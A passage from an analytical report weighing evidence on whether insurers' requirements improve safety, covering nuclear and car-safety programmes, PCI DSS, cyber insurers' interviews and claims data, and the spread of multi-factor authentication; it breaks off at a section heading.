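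Nuclear operators face the harshest penalty for failing to meet a private standard, because US law requires them to be insured. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they realised that their own plants faced large uninsured risks. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits operators' training, sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site and pools reports of incidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, charges lower premiums to plants that do well in these inspections.

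According to Trout and colleagues, serious incidents then fell sharply, and nuclear insurers kept more of the risk themselves instead of paying other insurers to take it. The second change is useful evidence because the insurers were risking their own money, though they may also have had more money available.

Serious accidents are so rare that it takes a long time to detect an improvement. Insurers had estimated one in about every 400 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one every four years on average, but there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of 12 years passing without one. American reactors have now gone several decades without a serious accident, so luck is a poor explanation. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and replaced equipment. Operators had also just seen an accident destroy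 a reactor worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and might have become more careful even without a discount.

The inspectors probably brought knowledge and motivation that neither the government nor an ordinary insurer could easily provide. They ran similar plants and knew where colleagues might cut corners. They also had a reason to be strict, because an accident at one plant could raise premiums and turn the public against all the plants.

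### What the stronger programmes had in common

The four insurer-backed programmes could learn from losses across a whole industry. The Closed Claims Project had files from many insurers, and nuclear operators shared their incidents. For cars, the best data came from the government, which records every fatal crash on American public roads, and this allowed Schumacher and colleagues to compare death rates in good and poor cars. Nobody has a similar record of every company that suffered a breach and the controls it had. Trout and colleagues report that major cyber insurers did not form a company to share such data until 2021, partly because each had hoped to profit from keeping its own.

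Their requirements were also easy to test. Inspectors can check whether a car's roof bears four times the car's weight or whether an operating theatre has a pulse oximeter. Many PCI DSS controls are just as testable, so this can't be the whole explanation. The difference may be that some safeguards last. A car's roof stays strong for years after the crash test, while a merchant can add an unprotected computer the day after the assessor leaves. Nuclear plants can also become less safe between inspections, but their inspectors come back and their insurer sees the results.

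Penalties help, but larger ones do not always work better. Carmakers redesigned their cars to avoid a bad rating, while many merchants let security controls lapse despite the threat of fines. A car that does badly in crash tests is certain to get a poor public rating, whereas a merchant that skips a security test will probably not be caught unless it suffers a breach.

The successful programmes also had time to work. Carmakers took about 18 years to get virtually every model up to a good rating in the first IIHS test, and the test was still worth passing at the end. Verizon counts 11 updates to PCI DSS in 21 years, and each one can give merchants new work before they have finished the old. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could learn faster with AI agents because the technology changes so quickly. They estimate that a cycle of development and use takes about eight months, compared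 with about ten years for cars. But they also say that data on AI losses goes out of date within months. Even an insurer that learns quickly could have the wrong requirements by the time its customers have met them.

It is hard to know how much the pace of change matters, because the successful programmes also had the advantage of dealing mainly with accidents, such as the electrical faults covered by the UL standard. Card thieves can study PCI DSS to find a way round it. AI agents present both problems. An agent that deletes the wrong files is more like a faulty appliance, and insurers might reduce such losses with a good test and a record of past failures. When a criminal tricks an agent into sending money, the problem is more like an attack on a payment system, and a test that used to work may miss newer methods.

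## What interviews and policy documents show about cyber insurers

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited insurers, risk managers, security experts and academics to a workshop near Washington to discuss what was holding back cyber insurance. The department wanted the market to grow because it hoped insurance would improve security. According to the department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), insurers could spread good practices by basing premiums on how well each company protected itself.

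Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, recall that insurers seemed likely to adapt faster than the government because they could change their demands every year when policies renewed, whereas the government might take many years to pass a single regulation.

The workshop participants saw several obstacles. Insurers had no agreed standards for comparing companies' security. They had plenty of data on breaches of personal information, because state laws forced companies to disclose them, but very little on other attacks. A fire safety engineer said fire insurers had an easier job because fires start in much the same ways every year and arson causes only about 7% of American fires, whereas computer attackers are usually skilled and keep changing their methods.

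The department held four such sessions between 2012 and 2014, according to *Cybersecurity Insurance*, a summary by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Officials later talked with insurers and security chiefs about a shared collection of incident records. In 2022, Schwarcz and Wolff point out, the government gave up waiting for insurers to collect the data, and President Biden signed a law requiring reports of attacks on critical infrastructure.

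### What policies and application forms contained

Insurers once inspected their customers closely. Woods and Wolff describe in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* how AIG, an early seller of cyber insurance, gave a 25% discount to customers with a security certificate from an outside auditor. The broker InsureTrust sent its own auditors to test clients' networks and told clients how to rebuild them. In 2000 one insurer estimated that the best companies in the business spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients reduce their risk.

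This was practical only while insurers had few customers. Cyber insurance proved very profitable, more insurers began selling it, and companies chose insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest demands. By the 2010s, many insurers relied on a form the customer filled in.

Several researchers have studied the documents from this period, and Woods and Moore compare those researchers' findings with nine interviews of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market. Romanosky and colleagues analysed 235 filings that insurers had made to American regulators, including policies, application forms and pricing formulas. They found that 45% of the formulas took no account of computer security. Some insurers admitted to regulators that they had guessed figures, looked at competitors' prices or borrowed prices from other kinds of insurance.

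These filings are good evidence because insurers did not write them to impress customers. However, underwriters may consider more than a formula includes. The Lloyd's underwriters told Woods and Moore that they gave discounts for a good overall impression of a company's security, though they couldn't say how much any single control was worth.

The application forms were not much more demanding than the formulas. A study of 44 forms found that they collected "only very rudimentary information" about technical systems. Woods and colleagues compared 24 forms with two widely used security standards and found that many skipped entire sections of the standards.

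Insurers also put few security duties into the policies themselves. One exception was a clause in some early policies that excluded data lost on unencrypted laptops and other portable devices, so companies had to either encrypt their laptops or pay for the loss themselves. It is hard to know how many companies encrypted their laptops because of the clause, since state laws gave them another good reason to do so. California's data breach law, which took effect in 2003, covered only unencrypted data, and many other states copied it. A company that lost an encrypted laptop therefore usually did not have to notify its customers.

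Insurers did more after an attack than before it. Talesh, a legal scholar, has called them "compliance managers" because they give customers access to lawyers, investigators and other specialists who handle a breach. Talesh found that customers valued this help, but thought it too early to say whether it did more good than harm. Much of this evidence came from industry conferences, webinars and marketing material, where insurers had a reason to praise their own services. A study of 70 claims, by Axon and colleagues, is better evidence that insurers gave this help. It also shows that much of the help was legal, since lawyers' services were the most common expense.

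Woods and Moore consider post-breach services the success story of cyber insurance. Insurers can see what they save when a specialist limits the damage from a breach, but not which attacks a security control prevented. They also note a conflict of interest between insurer and customer. A public apology might persuade a regulator to reduce a fine that the insurer would pay, but harm the customer's reputation, which the policy doesn't cover.

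### What underwriters knew about their customers

For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), Nurse, Axon and colleagues held a 90-minute discussion with 12 insurance professionals in Britain, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. The insurer AXIS paid for the research. The group was small, but its members were frank about their weaknesses, which makes their account more believable.

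Underwriters began with simple facts about a customer, such as its turnover, industry and number of employees. Headcount gave them a rough idea of how many computers the company had. One participant thought such facts got them 80% of the way to a price. Underwriters also asked about firewalls, staff training and software updates, and sometimes scanned the company's network from outside. Large companies sent their security chiefs to meetings, but small ones mostly just filled in a form, because insurers feared too many questions would drive them to a competitor.

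After selling a policy, the insurers learned very little about the customer until the policy came up for renewal about a year later. Customers usually had to report a takeover only if it was large, for example one involving more than about 15% of their revenue. An underwriter gave the example of a university that buys a tiny payment company. The university would suddenly face very different risks, but its insurer might not hear about the purchase.

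Competition also stopped insurers from acting on what they knew. One underwriter argued that a company that had not improved its security in 12 months should pay more, because the threats had grown. A colleague objected that no insurer could do this. The first underwriter conceded that after a 5% or 10% increase, a rival would offer last year's price and take the customer.

The group wanted to know more about cloud computing. Customers might mention they planned to move their systems to the cloud, but not how, or what they would do if the move went wrong. An actuary also wanted to know how many of an insurer's customers depended on Amazon's cloud service, since one failure there could lead to claims from all of them. Speakers at the 2012 workshop had raised the same concern and complained that cloud providers refused to accept liability for lost data.

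Neither group described insurers telling customers to avoid the cloud. Some insurers later found the cloud useful because a provider can show them a customer's actual security settings. Woods and Wolff report that Google arranged a special cyber policy for some of its cloud customers, at first only American companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion. In these cases insurers rewarded companies for using the cloud, or at least for using it in a way the insurer could check.

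### Ransomware and the hard market

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays the criminals, became the largest source of cyber insurance losses from about 2018. Woods and Wolff compiled figures from American regulators on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers spend on paying and handling claims. The table gives the figures for the four insurers that sold the most cyber insurance in the United States in 2018.

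| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 28.6% | 27.7% | 61.0% | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| AXA | 57.2% | 65.7% | 98.2% | 86.5% | 66.2% |
| AIG | 36.1% | 55.4% | 100.6% | 130.6% | 47.6% |
| Travelers | 22.5% | 32.1% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 34.8% |

In 2021 AIG spent about $1.31 on claims for every dollar of premium. Insurers responded with much higher prices, less generous cover and stricter security requirements, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the improvement in 2022. Doubling premiums halves an insurer's loss ratio if nothing else changes, but it doesn't make any customer safer. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

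Mott, Turner and colleagues studied the British market while this was happening, in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (2023). They interviewed 65 people between September 2021 and February 2022, then held a workshop that brought the total number of participants to 96. Of the 65 interviewees, 30 worked in the insurance industry and 18 in cybersecurity, but only seven worked for organisations that bought insurance. The study is therefore better evidence of what insurers demanded than of what their customers did in response.

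The interviewees all agreed that cyber insurance had become much harder to buy, and one said that premiums had roughly doubled in a year. They also listed very similar controls that insurers wanted. The most common were multi-factor authentication (MFA), offline backups, regular software updates, limits on remote access, and dividing a network into parts so that an intruder can't easily reach all of it. Insurers also wanted endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. Insurers have reason to exaggerate how strict they are, but brokers and security consultants gave similar accounts.

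The same researchers give more detail in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a report for RUSI, a British think tank. The report draws on the same round of interviews, so it does not independently confirm the first study. The researchers found that nearly all organisations needed MFA and off-site backups to get ransomware cover. A broker called MFA "almost the price of admission". Some insurers sold a policy on condition that the customer added missing controls within 30 or 60 days.

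The best evidence that these demands changed behaviour comes from an underwriter who described companies that failed to get cover, added the controls and returned two or three months later to buy a policy. Another said their firm had found 750 customers with a serious flaw in Microsoft's email server and contacted them by phone and email. Within a couple of weeks only five or six still had the flaw. Many would probably have fixed the widely publicised flaw anyway, but a small company with no security staff might not have known the public warnings applied to it.

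MacColl and colleagues note that insurers' requirements broadly matched British and American government advice on ransomware. Seeing what attacks did to others also gave companies a reason to adopt these controls. The requirements may have mattered most where a security chief already wanted MFA and could now tell the board that the company would lose its cover without it.

Mott and colleagues heard that insurers were avoiding whole sectors, including local government, education and parts of manufacturing. One broker said it had been almost impossible to find cover for new clients in these sectors, even those with excellent security. Refusing a whole sector may protect insurers' profits, but it gives organisations in that sector no reason to improve their security.

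Some very small companies, by contrast, could still buy a standard policy with few questions, because the insurer had little to lose. A security consultant explained that for a business turning over £500,000, it might be cheaper for the insurer to replace a laptop than to investigate. MacColl and colleagues found that even small organisations now had to answer extra questions to get ransomware cover, but some of the smallest did not need multi-factor authentication.

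### How insurers check the answers

A company can answer an insurer's questions truthfully and still be badly protected. Mott and colleagues heard about a customer that had told its insurer it made backups, but had not made one for 18 months. In another case they heard about, the form asked only whether the company had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. The company had installed it on all its computers but left it in "learning mode", in which it watched for attacks without blocking them.

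Questions about MFA have the same problem. A company may require it for remote access but not for administrators working inside the office, and a yes-or-no form cannot record the difference. Some forms also led careful companies to give misleading answers. One example from the discussion that Nurse and colleagues held was a form that asked whether a company tested its defences quarterly. A company that tested more often might have to answer no.

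A proper inspection would catch more of these faults, but it often costs too much. One consultant told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable security assessment cost at least £15,000, about as much as many organisations paid for their policy. The insurers also lacked staff who could interpret the answers. Some let junior underwriters with a year's experience offer cover worth millions of pounds.

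External scans, which check for weaknesses visible from the internet, are much cheaper. One such weakness is an open connection for controlling a computer remotely, which ransomware gangs also look for. An underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that the underwriter's firm refused any new customer with such an opening until the customer had closed it and the insurer had checked. This is a rare case of an insurer verifying a safeguard before selling a policy.

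But a scan doesn't detect most of what happens inside a network. A security consultant told Mott and colleagues that an insurer's scan had rated the consultant's company a very high risk. The scan had detected only a training network that the company left open for students to practise on.

An insurer that misses a false answer may discover it after an attack. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of MFA. The accusation was similar to the one against Cottage Health. Travelers and International Control Services soon agreed to cancel the policy. MacColl and colleagues cite the case as a sign that insurers were starting to enforce their requirements through contracts.

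Such cases can frighten other companies into checking their answers, but probably not many. Several insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they would rather keep good relationships with customers and gain market share than impose strict conditions on claims. Chubb chose a milder approach, in which a customer that leaves a known software flaw unpatched for too long pays a growing share of any resulting loss. This gives companies a reason to install patches without threatening to leave them with no cover.

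Lawyers can also stop insurers from learning what went wrong. After a breach, customers may sue the company and want to see any written report listing its mistakes. MacColl and colleagues cite an American study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, which found that lawyers routinely limited what investigators passed on. Insurers' claims staff often had to rely on phone calls. Several American interviewees confirmed this, though it may be less common in Britain, where companies face fewer lawsuits.

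This is partly the result of insurers' own choices. When most of their losses came from lawsuits over stolen data, putting a lawyer in charge of each breach made sense. But when investigators write less down, underwriters learn less about which controls failed and have more trouble deciding what to require from the next customer. Members of Nurse and colleagues' group complained that even in a well-documented case, claims staff might record the cost in detail but the technical cause only in an email.

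### Companies that have no cover

These requirements don't affect companies that don't want insurance. At the 2012 workshop, one insurer estimated that about 25% of companies had a cyber policy. Mott and colleagues cite a British government survey from 2022 in which 43% of businesses had some form of cyber insurance. The 43% figure may overstate insurers' influence, since some of these businesses have only a small cyber section in a wider policy, and insurers may ask few security questions before selling that cover.

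Global estimates are much rougher. One of Mott and colleagues' interviewees guessed that fewer than 10% of businesses bought cyber insurance. A survey by the security company Sophos found far higher rates among mid-sized organisations in 31 countries. Of those that ransomware had hit in the previous year, 89% had cover, compared with 70% of the rest. Some victims may have bought insurance after the attack, so this difference doesn't show that insurance attracts criminals.

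Stricter requirements can also mean that insurers reach fewer companies. Some large companies told the researchers that they were considering setting money aside for attacks instead of paying for expensive cover. A small company can't easily do that and may go without insurance. British law requires employers to insure against injuries to their staff, but it doesn't require them to buy cyber insurance.

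### Whether the requirements survive competition

Cyber insurance prices began to fall in 2023 and kept falling through 2025. Insurers therefore had to decide whether to keep their requirements or drop them to win customers.

The best-known requirements seem to have lasted so far. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical about cyber insurance, wrote in September 2025 that insurers sometimes required controls such as MFA. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, wrote in January 2026 that insurers had reached a consensus on requiring MFA and EDR. Neither account shows how often insurers make exceptions for customers they want to keep.

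Insurers' MFA requirement might survive competition when other requirements don't. If most companies already have MFA, an insurer that stops asking for it can attract only a few new customers, and they are likely to be risky. Requirements that many companies still find expensive, such as dividing up an old network, are more likely to be dropped, because an insurer that waives them could win a lot of business. External scans should also survive competition fairly well, since they take almost none of the customer's time.

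Schwarcz and Wolff still conclude that cyber insurance has done little to improve security. In their view, most insurers base their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends money on better security doesn't get a lower premium. They think insurers never worked out which controls mattered most or how to make sure customers maintained them. The surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, which suggests that they had learned little about the risk from years of selling policies.

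Trout replies that insurers have recently begun to solve these problems. They now scan customers continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, and some get information directly from cloud providers. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable again, but higher prices could explain that. Woods and Wolff found that many insurers with access to automated data still sent questionnaires. Some of what an insurer needs to know, such as who is responsible for security in a company, does not show up in a scan.

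The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Schwarcz and Wolff mainly describe prices, and the evidence supports them, because insurers have rarely offered a discount large enough to pay for a new control. Trout's strongest evidence is about the conditions for getting a policy at all. Those conditions became much stricter after 2020, and they can change the behavior of companies that would not respond to a discount.

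The sceptics have the better case for the years before 2020, when insurers could have asked for stronger security but mostly didn't. Since then, insurers have probably persuaded a good number of companies to adopt MFA and better backups sooner than they otherwise would have. The interviews can't show how many, because the researchers spoke to few buyers and did not follow similar companies without insurance over the same period.

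## What claims data and surveys show about the controls insurers require

The interviews could not measure how many companies added controls to satisfy their insurers, or whether those companies then had fewer losses. Claims data and surveys provide some numbers on both. Adoption and losses need separate evidence, because insurers might push customers into a control that does little good, or require an effective one that customers were already adopting for other reasons.

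### Marsh McLennan's 2023 study

The best-known figures on losses come from Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh's clients answer hundreds of questions about their security in a self-assessment that Marsh also uses for insurance applications. Marsh McLennan's 2023 report *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares these answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counts both paid claims and reported incidents that led to no insured loss. About 9.6% of organisations had an event of either kind.

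For each control, the analysts divided one event rate by another:

score = event rate without the control ÷ event rate with the control

If 10% of organisations without a control had an event and 5% of those with it did, the control would score 2. A score above 1 means that organisations with the control were less likely to have an event.

| Control | Score | Event rate with the control, compared with the rate without it |
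|---|---|---|
| Hardening (tools that enforce secure settings) | 5.58 | 82% lower |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% lower |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 55% lower |
| Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 54% lower |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 43% lower |
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 | 20% lower |
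| MFA for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | 18% higher |
| MFA for the most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 | 19% higher |
| All three kinds of MFA | 1.44 | 31% lower |

Hardening means replacing weak default settings on computers and software with secure ones. Marsh McLennan found hardening's high score surprising because most insurers had been prioritizing other controls, including MFA and EDR software.

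MFA scored well only when an organisation used it in all three places, which makes sense because an intruder needs only one unprotected login. But that doesn't explain why organisations with MFA on their administrator accounts had more events than those without it. Marsh McLennan interpreted scores below 1 as no discernible effect. MFA is very unlikely to attract attacks, so the two groups probably differed in some other way. For example, organisations that had valuable data or had recently been attacked may have been more likely to install MFA.

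The same problem affects the hardening score. Because 96% of organisations reported hardening, the score depends on the 4% that didn't. If the published figures all describe the same organisations, about 45% of that group had an event, compared with 8% of the rest. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 18 organisations out of 40. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but an organisation that lacks something 96% of its peers have is probably behind in other ways too. The analysts considered one control at a time and did not adjust for size, industry or other controls, so the score also reflects the effects of whatever tends to accompany hardening.

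The answers also came from organisations that wanted insurance and had a reason to say they had the controls. Insurers were already rejecting applicants without MFA during the hard market, and those they still accepted without it may have had other strengths, which would make MFA look less useful than it was. The study left out backups, one of the controls insurers insisted on most, because it measured only how often events happened, and backups mainly reduce the damage.

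Marsh McLennan sells security advice as well as insurance, so it benefits when clients think controls are worth buying. But the low scores it reported for MFA are more believable because it had been telling clients to adopt MFA.

### Studies that look beyond a single control

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies of controls and real incidents, 11 of them from industry. They found the best evidence for reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers, which includes hardening, and for installing patches quickly. Both worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, and Woods was also at the University of Edinburgh. They were reassured that the evidence favoured routine maintenance over products a company could sell.

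Woods and Seymour's review found that MFA protected individual accounts much more than it protected organisations. A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA reduced the risk of a break-in by 99%. A study of Google accounts found that requiring approval through the user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may lose much of this benefit by introducing MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers than the average account holder.

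Comparisons between companies with and without a security control can mislead. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (MFA) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help a company restore its files, so it probably didn't cause the difference. Companies with MFA were probably better prepared in general.

Woods and Seymour conclude that policies requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because the quality of a control matters more than whether a company has it. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a requirement may do little good if the insurer accepts a company's answer on a form as proof of compliance.

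The choice of technology may matter as much as the safeguards around it. In claims data the review cites from the insurer At-Bay, 0.19% of companies running Microsoft's email server themselves made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. The companies may have differed in other ways, but these figures don't support the idea that avoiding the cloud was safer.

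Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to correct for such differences. They used a compulsory government survey that asked Israeli companies about 20 controls and any attacks they had handled in the past year. In the raw data, companies with more controls had more incidents, partly because many had added controls after an attack. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, warn that simple statistics often produce such spurious results.

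To get round this, Gandal and colleagues studied 993 companies that knew about security guidance the government had issued in June 2017. They treated full adoption of the guidance as a sign that a company had strengthened its security before the surveyed incidents, which took place in 2019 or later. They used this to estimate the controls' effect, allowing for company size, industry and internet use. The link then reversed, and more controls meant fewer incidents. For large companies that sold online and used cloud services, they estimated that adopting six basic controls, including MFA and regular updates, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

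That estimate is probably too high. Companies that fully adopted the guidance had 15.8 controls on average, and 42% of them handled an incident. The other companies had 14.7 controls on average, and 49% handled an incident. If the controls explained the whole difference, one extra control would lower a company's chance of an incident by about six percentage points, which is a large effect for a single control. Companies that worked through 140 pages of guidance were probably also more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, and the method counts the effect of that care as an effect of the controls.

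The survey also counted attacks that companies had repelled, and only about a tenth of companies with an incident reported any harm. Still, the study is evidence that basic controls together prevent some incidents, and it is better evidence than a simple comparison. It does not estimate the effect of MFA alone.

### The 2025 update

By 2025, about 90% to 100% of the organisations in Marsh's data reported having MFA, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). The new study therefore paid more attention to how well organisations used their controls. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives three of the main results:

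- Organisations with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with other kinds.
- Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops covered by EDR went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.
- Organisations that regularly practised their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

Phishing-resistant MFA counters a newer attack in which a criminal sends the victim to a fake site that passes everything the victim enters, including the code from their phone, to the real login page. The criminal then steals the session cookie that keeps the victim logged in. Phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware keys, work only with the real site's address, so the fake site can't use them.

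The result for practice drills is a reason to be cautious about the other two. Drills prepare staff for what to do after an intruder gets in, so they should not do much to keep intruders out. Marsh McLennan thinks drills lead organisations to improve their other controls, which is possible. But well-run organisations are also more likely to hold drills. If good management can produce a 13% difference for drills, it could easily produce the 9% difference for phishing-resistant MFA.

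*No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026) gives a fuller account of the update and argues that MFA now scores poorly because nearly everyone has it. Herzenstein writes for a company that sells phishing-resistant logins. The argument is partly right, since an insurer learns little from a question that nearly every applicant answers the same way. But when few organisations lack a control, its score becomes less certain, not necessarily closer to 1. In 2023 hardening had the highest score of all, although 96% of organisations reported it.

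Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that organisations had fewer breaches if their EDR software blocked attacks. This fits what insurers had already learned from claims, including one from a customer that had left its EDR software in learning mode.

### Cyber Essentials and insurers' claims totals

The NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity agency, says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The data come from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate, and that company has an interest in the scheme's success. In 2024 the cybersecurity minister cited the figure as evidence that the scheme was working.

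An earlier version of the comparison found a difference of 80%. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), that version compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy. This is better than comparing customers of different insurers, because the policies cover the same losses. CyberSmart sells help with certification, but it took the figure from the NCSC's annual review.

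The certificate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held one in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Those that volunteered were probably more careful to begin with. Some may also have forgotten that the certificate came with free insurance, and so not claimed after an attack. A company that had paid for the same policy would be more likely to remember it.

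There is some technical reason to think the controls help. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which researchers checked 200 known software flaws against four imaginary companies' networks. The Cyber Essentials controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected those networks. But the researchers assumed that companies installed patches on time, and they picked the flaws at random, whereas criminals pick the most useful ones. The study therefore shows that the controls are relevant to many flaws, but the 98.5% figure is not an estimate of the share of attacks they would stop.

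Insurers and brokers also publish yearly claims totals, but these are weak evidence about controls. *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the broker Marsh partly credited better controls, such as MFA, for the fall. However, claims began to rise again late in the year. In 2024, clients of Aon, a rival broker, reported 22% more incidents than in 2023, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, a body of American insurance regulators. Most large companies probably had MFA in both 2024 and 2025, so something else must explain much of the change.

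Fewer claims do not necessarily mean smaller losses. Herzenstein cites figures from the insurer Chubb, whose large American customers made 34% fewer claims in 2025. But for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the average claim doubled to about $4.4 million. Controls may have stopped the simpler attacks but not the most damaging ones, or Chubb may have changed which companies it insured.

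Criminals also change their tactics once they have broken in. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that 40% of its large cyber claims in the first half of 2025 involved stolen data, up from 25% in 2024. Backups let a company restore its files without paying a ransom, but they don't stop a criminal from threatening to publish stolen data. A control such as backups can therefore work as intended but do less to reduce total losses as tactics change.

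### What companies say they changed for insurance

Surveys on adoption report very high figures, and most come from companies that sell security products. *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024* (Sophos, 2024) draws on a research firm's survey of 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 14 countries, all at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Among the 4,498 with cyber insurance, 97% said they had invested in their defences to improve their insurance position, and 63% called the investment major. Of those that invested, 76% said it had helped them get cover they could not have got otherwise, and 67% said it had lowered their costs.

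If that were accurate, insurers would have changed nearly every customer's security within a year or so, but the question encouraged a yes. The question was whether the organisation had invested in its defences "to optimize your cyber insurance position", so a company that had planned the spending anyway could easily agree. Among respondents who had invested, 99.6% said it had helped their insurance position, and 99% reported other benefits. Answers this uniform suggest that many people chose the favourable option. The survey didn't cover which controls they had added or whether they would have bought them without insurance.

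*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) repeats the 76% figure less accurately, stating that 76% of surveyed companies increased their investment in order to apply for insurance. Sophos asked only companies that said they had invested, and it asked what the investment achieved, not why they made it. The report, published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, also cites a survey by the security vendor Delinea in which 96% of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them.

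Netwrix, another security vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security professionals and got much lower figures than Sophos. IT Security Guru (2023) reports that 28% of organisations made changes to reduce their premium and 22% had to improve their security to be eligible. Netwrix had the same commercial interest as Sophos, so question wording and the choice of respondents probably explain much of the gap. The lower figures are more plausible because they refer to specific changes made for a specific purpose.

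Some companies also use insurance as an alternative to better security. In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) studied listed companies using security scores from an outside firm. Some strengthened their defences before a breach, while others bought insurance and held more cash. This is hard to reconcile with Sophos's finding that 97% of buyers improved their security for their insurer, although large listed companies may have more freedom to choose than the mid-sized ones Sophos surveyed.

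Marsh's two studies show how use of individual controls changed, at least among organisations applying for insurance. Herzenstein and Risk & Insurance report these changes:

| Control | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| EDR or similar | 82% | 91% |
| Testing email attachments in isolation | 75% | 83% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 27% |

Insurers had asked about EDR more than about testing attachments, but use of both rose by similar amounts. Control of administrator accounts was also among insurers' top three demands in 2023, yet the one measure of it in the table fell. These figures are not evidence that insurers' attention was enough to get organisations to adopt a difficult control. They start too late to cover the early years of the hard market, when insurers may have had most of their effect. The organisations in the two studies may also have differed.

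Risk & Insurance reports that the share of organisations with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% in 2023 to 89% in 2025. Much of the rise may come from a change in the question, because the 2023 figure counted only organisations aiming to patch within seven days, while the 2025 figure seems to count any target.

### What caused the spread of MFA

Insurers probably deserve some of the credit for companies' adoption of MFA because they were willing to refuse customers without it, and they still are. American cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, according to Herzenstein. Yet a British broker said that year that insurers who might once have considered a company without MFA would now probably answer with "an outright no".

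Ransomware is the most obvious alternative explanation for companies' adoption of these controls, though some of its effect came through insurers' stricter demands. In Sophos' survey, more than a third of insured organisations said a past cyberattack was one reason they bought a policy. Many of them would have wanted MFA even if insurers hadn't required it. Even Marsh, an insurance broker, attributed new cybersecurity spending to ransomware and attacks through suppliers in *Rising third-party risks and persistent ransomware threats drive increased cybersecurity investments* (2025).

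Governments were asking for MFA too. From 2018, New York required many financial companies to use it for remote access to their networks, and a 2021 presidential order required it across US federal agencies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that the spread of stolen passwords has raised legal expectations of phishing-resistant MFA. Rules do not guarantee adoption, however. Only 39% of the Israeli companies that knew about their government's guidance said they had fully implemented it.

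Software vendors could reach companies that neither insurers nor regulators had contacted, as Microsoft did with its new default for Office macros. Microsoft began turning on multi-factor authentication (MFA) by default for new business cloud customers in 2019 and for existing ones in 2022. Salesforce required its customers to use MFA from February 2022.

All of this happened within a few years, so the dates alone cannot show why companies adopted MFA. The types of login they protected are better evidence. Microsoft's default covered accounts in its own cloud, such as email, but not a company's older remote access system or the administrator accounts on the company's own servers, which insurers specifically asked about. If MFA spread to those logins among insured companies, insurers or fear of ransomware would explain it better than Microsoft's default.

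Pain and Romanosky cite estimates that only around 10% of small and medium-sized companies worldwide have cyber insurance. Insurers cannot have directly caused much of the adoption of these controls among the other 90%, though a large insured customer might have required them. For small companies, vendors' default settings probably mattered more than insurers' requirements.

Even a clear penalty in an insurance policy may not persuade an organisation to adopt a control fully. When the Canadian city of Hamilton suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024, many city departments did not have MFA, even though the city's insurance excluded losses caused by a lack of it. According to Herzenstein, the insurer refused about C$5 million in claims, and the city's recovery cost C$18.3 million in total. The case may have persuaded other organisations to check their own logins.

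Insurers probably sped up the use of MFA for remote access and administrator accounts at mid-sized and large companies that wanted cover. Most of them would probably have adopted it eventually because of ransomware, and none of the surveys shows how much sooner they did so because of insurers.

### How a study could separate the causes

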